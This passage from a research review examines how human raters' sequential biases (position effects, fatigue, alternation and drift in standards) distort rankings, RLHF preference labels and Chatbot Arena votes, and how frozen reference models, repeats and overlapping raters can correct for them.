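Reasonable scores can produce a wrong ranking. If the circles are numbered from 1 (smallest) to 5 (largest) and appear in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, their scores without random error are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 2/6, so circle 2 scores below circle 1. When 50 workers saw this order, only 10 scored circle 2 above circle 1.

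The correction algorithm infers the rank that best explains each score. A score of 2/6 on the fifth item means that it ranks second from the bottom, so the algorithm inserts circle 2 just above circle 1 and recovers the true order.

With real workers, the algorithm often overcorrects. On the data from all 120 orders, the raw scores already gave a good ranking, because position effects were small on average. Workers also seem to have had expectations before they started, for example that no circle would be bigger than the screen. Wang and Pananjady allow for this by treating each worker as having already seen some imaginary items. More imaginary items mean a smaller correction. Five or ten worked well in the follow-up experiment, but choosing the number may require test items whose true order is known.

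The model also leaves out anchoring on previous scores, the effect Mathur and colleagues found. Wang and Pananjady recommend using the algorithm only as a supplement, for instance to flag a job candidate whose corrected rank differs from the raw one. They add that full-time essay graders do not need such careful correction because they see enough essays to learn what the whole pool is like. The same is probably true of people who rate hundreds of similar AI answers.

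### Fatigue and runs of identical labels

Tired raters may repeat their last label, which is the opposite of what the gambler's fallacy predicts. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After a training round, the students labelled seven batches of about 500 tweets. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two students and weaker for the third.

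The finished dataset is about 42% negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive. Labels in those proportions, in random order, would form runs averaging about 1.6 labels. The students' early runs were a little shorter than that and their later runs were longer, as would happen if they tended to alternate labels at first and repeat them later. This is only suggestive, because the mix of tweets may have changed between batches.

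Agreement among the students fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The sharpest drop came between the fourth and fifth batches, when runs of five or more identical labels also became more common. Bing's judges also showed signs of fatigue. As a session went on, they worked faster, the scores they gave rose by about one point in a hundred per hour, and consecutive scores grew closer together.

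Fatigue of this kind makes b positive, so it can cancel out the gambler's fallacy in pooled data. This may have happened when Mathur and colleagues included every worker in the event task. A b close to zero is therefore weak evidence that raters judged each item on its own.

Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute much of the fall in agreement to scheduling. Agreement was 98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 65 on tweets whose first and last labels were more than a day apart. They recommend having annotators complete each batch within a set period. But three people who reach the same tweet in the same minute are probably working through the same list at the same pace. The students could not see each other's labels in the software, but seeing the tweets in the same order, or talking to each other, might still explain some of the agreement.

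### Recent tests closer to AI ratings

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested order effects on people checking an AI system's work. They told 713 participants that a model, which did not actually exist, had drawn a box around the face in each of a set of blurred photographs. Participants had six seconds to confirm or move each box. In the first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 images, and the boxes were right 60% of the time overall. For one group, accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, and for another it fell from 80% to 40%.

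The order slightly affected how closely participants followed the model and had a small, inconsistent effect on the accuracy of their corrections. In a second experiment, which had two sessions with a supposed update between them, order did not affect how closely participants followed the model. The results are reassuring, but they concern long stretches of good or bad output, not the effect of the previous item. A face also has a correct location, so raters have a firmer standard than when they judge whether an answer is helpful.

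*Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people correcting AI-generated labels, likewise found evidence against the idea that people form a strong and lasting first impression of the AI's accuracy. Bonuses for the best performers made little difference to the quality of the corrections. By contrast, paying the loan officers for accuracy had nearly eliminated alternation, though alternation is a different measure from correction quality.

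*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, checks for drift in its labels. Two annotators marked passages as annoying or not, in random order and with 80 hidden repeats each. On passages from 2026, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day, but was flat within each batch. Hidden repeats are a good way to detect a change of standard because the item stays the same, but this annotator changed only two repeats to "annoying", too few to show whether the standard had changed. The random order spread the shift across all types of passage, so comparisons between types are safer than the overall rates.

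Raters' inconsistency can bias RLHF data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data and found that the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. They point to weakly held opinions, different readings of the same question, and preferences that people form on the spot from context. The preceding items are part of that context, but measuring their influence requires knowing what each rater saw. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, RLHF datasets often include timestamps, include rater identities less reliably, and usually lack records of what a rater saw earlier. With both timestamps and identities, researchers could reconstruct much of each rater's sequence and estimate b.

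## Votes on chatbot answers

Chatbot Arena's public voting log has timestamps and voter identifiers, so researchers can follow the same voters over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used it to ask whether people's standards for AI answers change. Voters grew steadily harsher toward models that had not changed, but a strong model in one comparison did not make them harsher in the next.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

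Arena visitors compare answers from two models and can reject both by voting "both are bad". The site picks the models and reveals their names only after the vote. Chen and colleagues kept the 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were frozen. Each was either a dated version that the vendor published as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, or a model that anyone could download. They left out names such as gemini-pro, which a vendor can attach to a new model at any time.

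Their regression gives each pair of models its own baseline:

chance of "both are bad" = baseline for this pair + β × months since May 2023 + prompt characteristics + random error

The baseline accounts for how good the two models are, so β reflects only changes in the verdicts on the same pair. It was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), against an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The "both are bad" share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

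The direction of this trend is more certain than its speed. The year 2024 accounts for 92% of the votes, and most pairs stayed on the site for only a few months, so the long trend combines many short ones. At 1.71 points a month, the rise over fifteen months would be about 26 points. The month-by-month estimates show a rise of 17.8 points, or 1.2 a month, and the few pairs that lasted at least six months rose by 1.1 a month.

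The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while ties hardly changed. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and this share had a trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). The 95% interval includes changes of up to 1.9 points in either direction over a period when "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023. It fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes and few models, and then recovered about half of the loss.

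If raters become harsher, their votes can hide improvements in the models. An average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

### Prompts, serving and interface

People may have started asking harder questions. The log has no prompt text, but it has labels for language, code, math and seven kinds of difficulty. Adjusting for these and for the length of the conversation lowered the trend only to 1.57. On easy English prompts without follow-up questions, it was 1.30. The best check would be to compare identical prompts in both years. For prompts that the log flags as recurring often, the trend was 1.61, but its standard error of 0.96 makes it too imprecise to tell much from.

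A company can also change a model's hidden instructions or length limits without changing the model itself. Chen and colleagues checked for such changes by testing whether answer length stayed stable, and only 8 of 40 models passed. The trend for pairs of those 8 models was 1.16. Answers from Llama 3 70B, a downloadable model, grew about 6% longer each month even after adjusting for the opponent, prompt length and language, so either its settings or people's requests must have changed in ways not recorded in the log. Because of such unrecorded changes, 1.16 is a safer estimate than 1.71, although it comes from a different mix of models and months.

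To test whether redesigns of the voting page had led people to choose "both are bad" more often, the researchers used the public history of the page's code, which had 56 changes, eleven of them large. A redesign with that effect should have made the share of those votes jump on that date. The jumps at the large changes averaged 1.6 percentage points in size, the same as at 36 comparison dates. Between changes, the share still rose by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely the researchers divided the period.

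The remaining explanation is that the voters changed. Among 24,508 identifiers seen over at least a month, votes from the same identifier became harsher by 1.90 points a month. An identifier is a scrambled network address, so people in one office may share it. Newcomers provide separate evidence, because their first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later that they arrived. They probably brought higher standards from using AI elsewhere. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether voters expected more or had become better at spotting flaws.

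### A test for contrast

If contrast affected these votes, a voter who had just seen a strong model should have been more likely to reject both of the next two answers. The site chooses the models, so Chen and colleagues could test this by comparing each vote with the higher of the two model ratings in the voter's previous comparison. The ratings use the chess scale, on which a 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%.

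Each extra 100 rating points of model strength in the previous comparison changed the chance of a "both are bad" vote by −0.11 percentage points (standard error 0.09). The top of the 95% interval is about +0.07, so a previous model 400 rating points stronger (a ten-to-one favorite) would add no more than 0.3 percentage points. When the researchers compared each voter's votes only with that voter's other votes, the estimate was −0.25 (standard error 0.09), meaning voters were slightly less likely to choose "both are bad" after seeing a strong model.

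This sequential effect is much weaker than the one Radbruch and Schiprowski found among interviewers. One possible reason is that their effect was strongest when consecutive candidates were similar, whereas an Arena voter can ask about tax law and then about a poem.

The test uses a model's average strength instead of the quality of the answer the voter read, so it could miss a contrast effect that only brilliant or terrible answers produce. A general contrast effect should still show up, because stronger models give better answers on average. The previous recorded vote may also be days old, or may belong to someone else on the same network.

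The test also uses "both are bad" votes as its outcome, so it cannot show whether choosing the left answer makes a voter more likely to choose the right one next time. No published study seems to have tested this on preference labels. Data for such a test exist. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used the same Arena log, with 1.8 million votes, and two other public releases with more than 100,000 votes each. The Arena log has everything needed to estimate b for the side chosen.

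Researchers have instead measured fixed preferences for one side. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that annotators favored the second of two responses by 5.1 percentage points, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *PRISM-X* (2026) found a mild preference for the right-hand side. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that the model labelled A won 49.9% of decisive votes on compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. That suggests little fixed preference for either side, but it does not rule out alternation, because a voter who switched sides every time would also split their votes evenly.

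### Alternation and drift in preference labels

Suppose a rater would normally pick the better answer 70% of the time, but is 5 percentage points less likely to pick the side they chose last. After choosing left, they pick the better answer 65% of the time if it is on the left and 75% if it is on the right. If the software assigns sides at random, both cases are equally common, so the rater still picks the better answer 70% of the time on average.

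About 5% of this rater's labels would still differ from what they would have been without the lean. (The formula for reversed decisions gives the same figure with b = −0.10.) Half of the changed labels switch to the better answer and half to the worse one. A reward model trained on many such labels would still learn the correct difference in scores. If the lean instead shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, the average drops only slightly, to about 69.8%.

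This result depends on randomly assigning the systems to sides. If a developer always put the better system on the left, the rater would often have just chosen left and would therefore lean toward the right on the next vote. The better system's share of votes would fall to about 68%.

Drift can move every rater in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe this by letting the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula depend on the rater's state, such as their mood or fatigue:

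P(rater in state s prefers A to B) = σ(score of A in state s − score of B in state s)

If a change in raters' state lowers both answers' scores equally, the difference between the scores stays the same, and so does the preference. But if raters grow tired of long answers after months of reading chatbot prose, the longer answer's score falls further than the shorter one's, and the preference changes.

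In the simplest model of drift, the average preference is p₀ + f × δ, where p₀ is the preference without drift, f is the share of labels that raters give in the changed state, and δ is how far that state moves the preference. If f is 20% and δ is 15 points, an even choice becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would measure the 53% more precisely but would not remove the 3-point shift.

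A reward model that fits those labels gives the favored answer a lead of about 0.12 points when it should have none. The final stage of training then multiplies the odds of producing that answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. These values of f, δ and λ are illustrative.

If a developer pools accept-or-reject labels from 2023 and 2024, an older model's answers may look better simply because people judged them earlier.

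### How consistent raters are to begin with

Preference labels are unstable even without a sequential effect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. Still, about a third of the choices changed, compared with the 5% that alternation changed in the example.

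The 70% rater in that example would agree with their own earlier choice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), about the same as the participants with slight preferences. Adding the 5-point lean would not change this figure if different items came before the pair each time. Repeat ratings therefore measure overall inconsistency well, but they cannot reveal alternation.

Reward models can still work well with a fair amount of random error in their training labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models of two sizes on a public dataset after randomly swapping some of the preferred and rejected answers. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

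Errors on close calls did much more damage than errors on clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model's preference changed on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% after reversing the clearest pairs. The gambler's fallacy should also have its largest effect on close calls, as it did with the umpires. But Wu reversed every pair in the group, while alternation changes only some labels, and in both directions. Random swaps of 5% would lower the rater's 70% to 68%, whereas alternation leaves it at 70% if the answers are placed on random sides. Alternation of this size would probably do a reward model little harm, but a drift toward one kind of answer could do more harm with fewer changed labels.

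### Frozen references, repeats and overlapping raters

Researchers can also use frozen models to correct for drift. Suppose people reject a chatbot's answers 12% of the time in January and 20% in June. If rejections of frozen pairs rose by 7 points over the same months, the chatbot accounts for about 1 point of the 8-point rise.

Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen frozen models. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. This correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month and the number of models that seemed to be getting worse from seventeen to three.

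A frozen model still gets new prompts, so Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed prompts with stored answers would be a stricter reference. The stored answers must then appear on screen in the same way as new ones, because the effect of display on votes is large enough that it could easily be mistaken for drift. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 265 answers that compar:IA had shown both gradually, as the model wrote them, and all at once. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also rated the instant version less complete and more often called it incorrect.

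AI judges need references too, because a new version may apply a different standard. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) estimated that one such update would make essay scores seem to fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of human scores, with no change in the essays. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false decline on average. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a fixed set of human-labeled items for the same purpose, so any change in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge.

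To check individual raters, a project can mix a few old pairs into new work, with the sides swapped. If a rater is merely inconsistent, their changes should go in both directions, while drift should move most of the changes the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used RLHF datasets seldom have such repeats and suggest adding a small set. Asking raters to check their own choices is a poor substitute. In Wu's experiment, 50 participants had to justify choices that the software had secretly switched, and they missed 91% of the switches.

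When raters join or leave, a project also needs overlap between them. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 reviews of an AI system that conducts job interviews. One reviewer scored recordings in every batch. A second joined in May, took about half of each later batch, and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower on the main index. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month because the second reviewer's lower scores offset the system's improvement. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.102 a month.

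They could make this adjustment because both reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches. The adjustment requires that neither reviewer gets harder recordings than the other. A single correction may not be enough, because the second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations harsher about delays but only 0.13 harsher about the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito note that if both reviewers' standards had drifted together, the change would have looked like a change in the AI system. Overlapping raters therefore work best alongside frozen references, which can reveal a shared drift.

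Correcting for drift can hide a real failure. If people now rely on chatbots for harder work, an answer that was good enough in 2023 may be inadequate today. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the raw rejection rate and the corrected one. The corrected rate is the right one for deciding whether a model has become worse, and the raw rate for deciding whether it still meets its users' needs. For training, recent labels may be the better guide to what people want, as long as developers do not mix them with older labels as if the standard had stayed the same.
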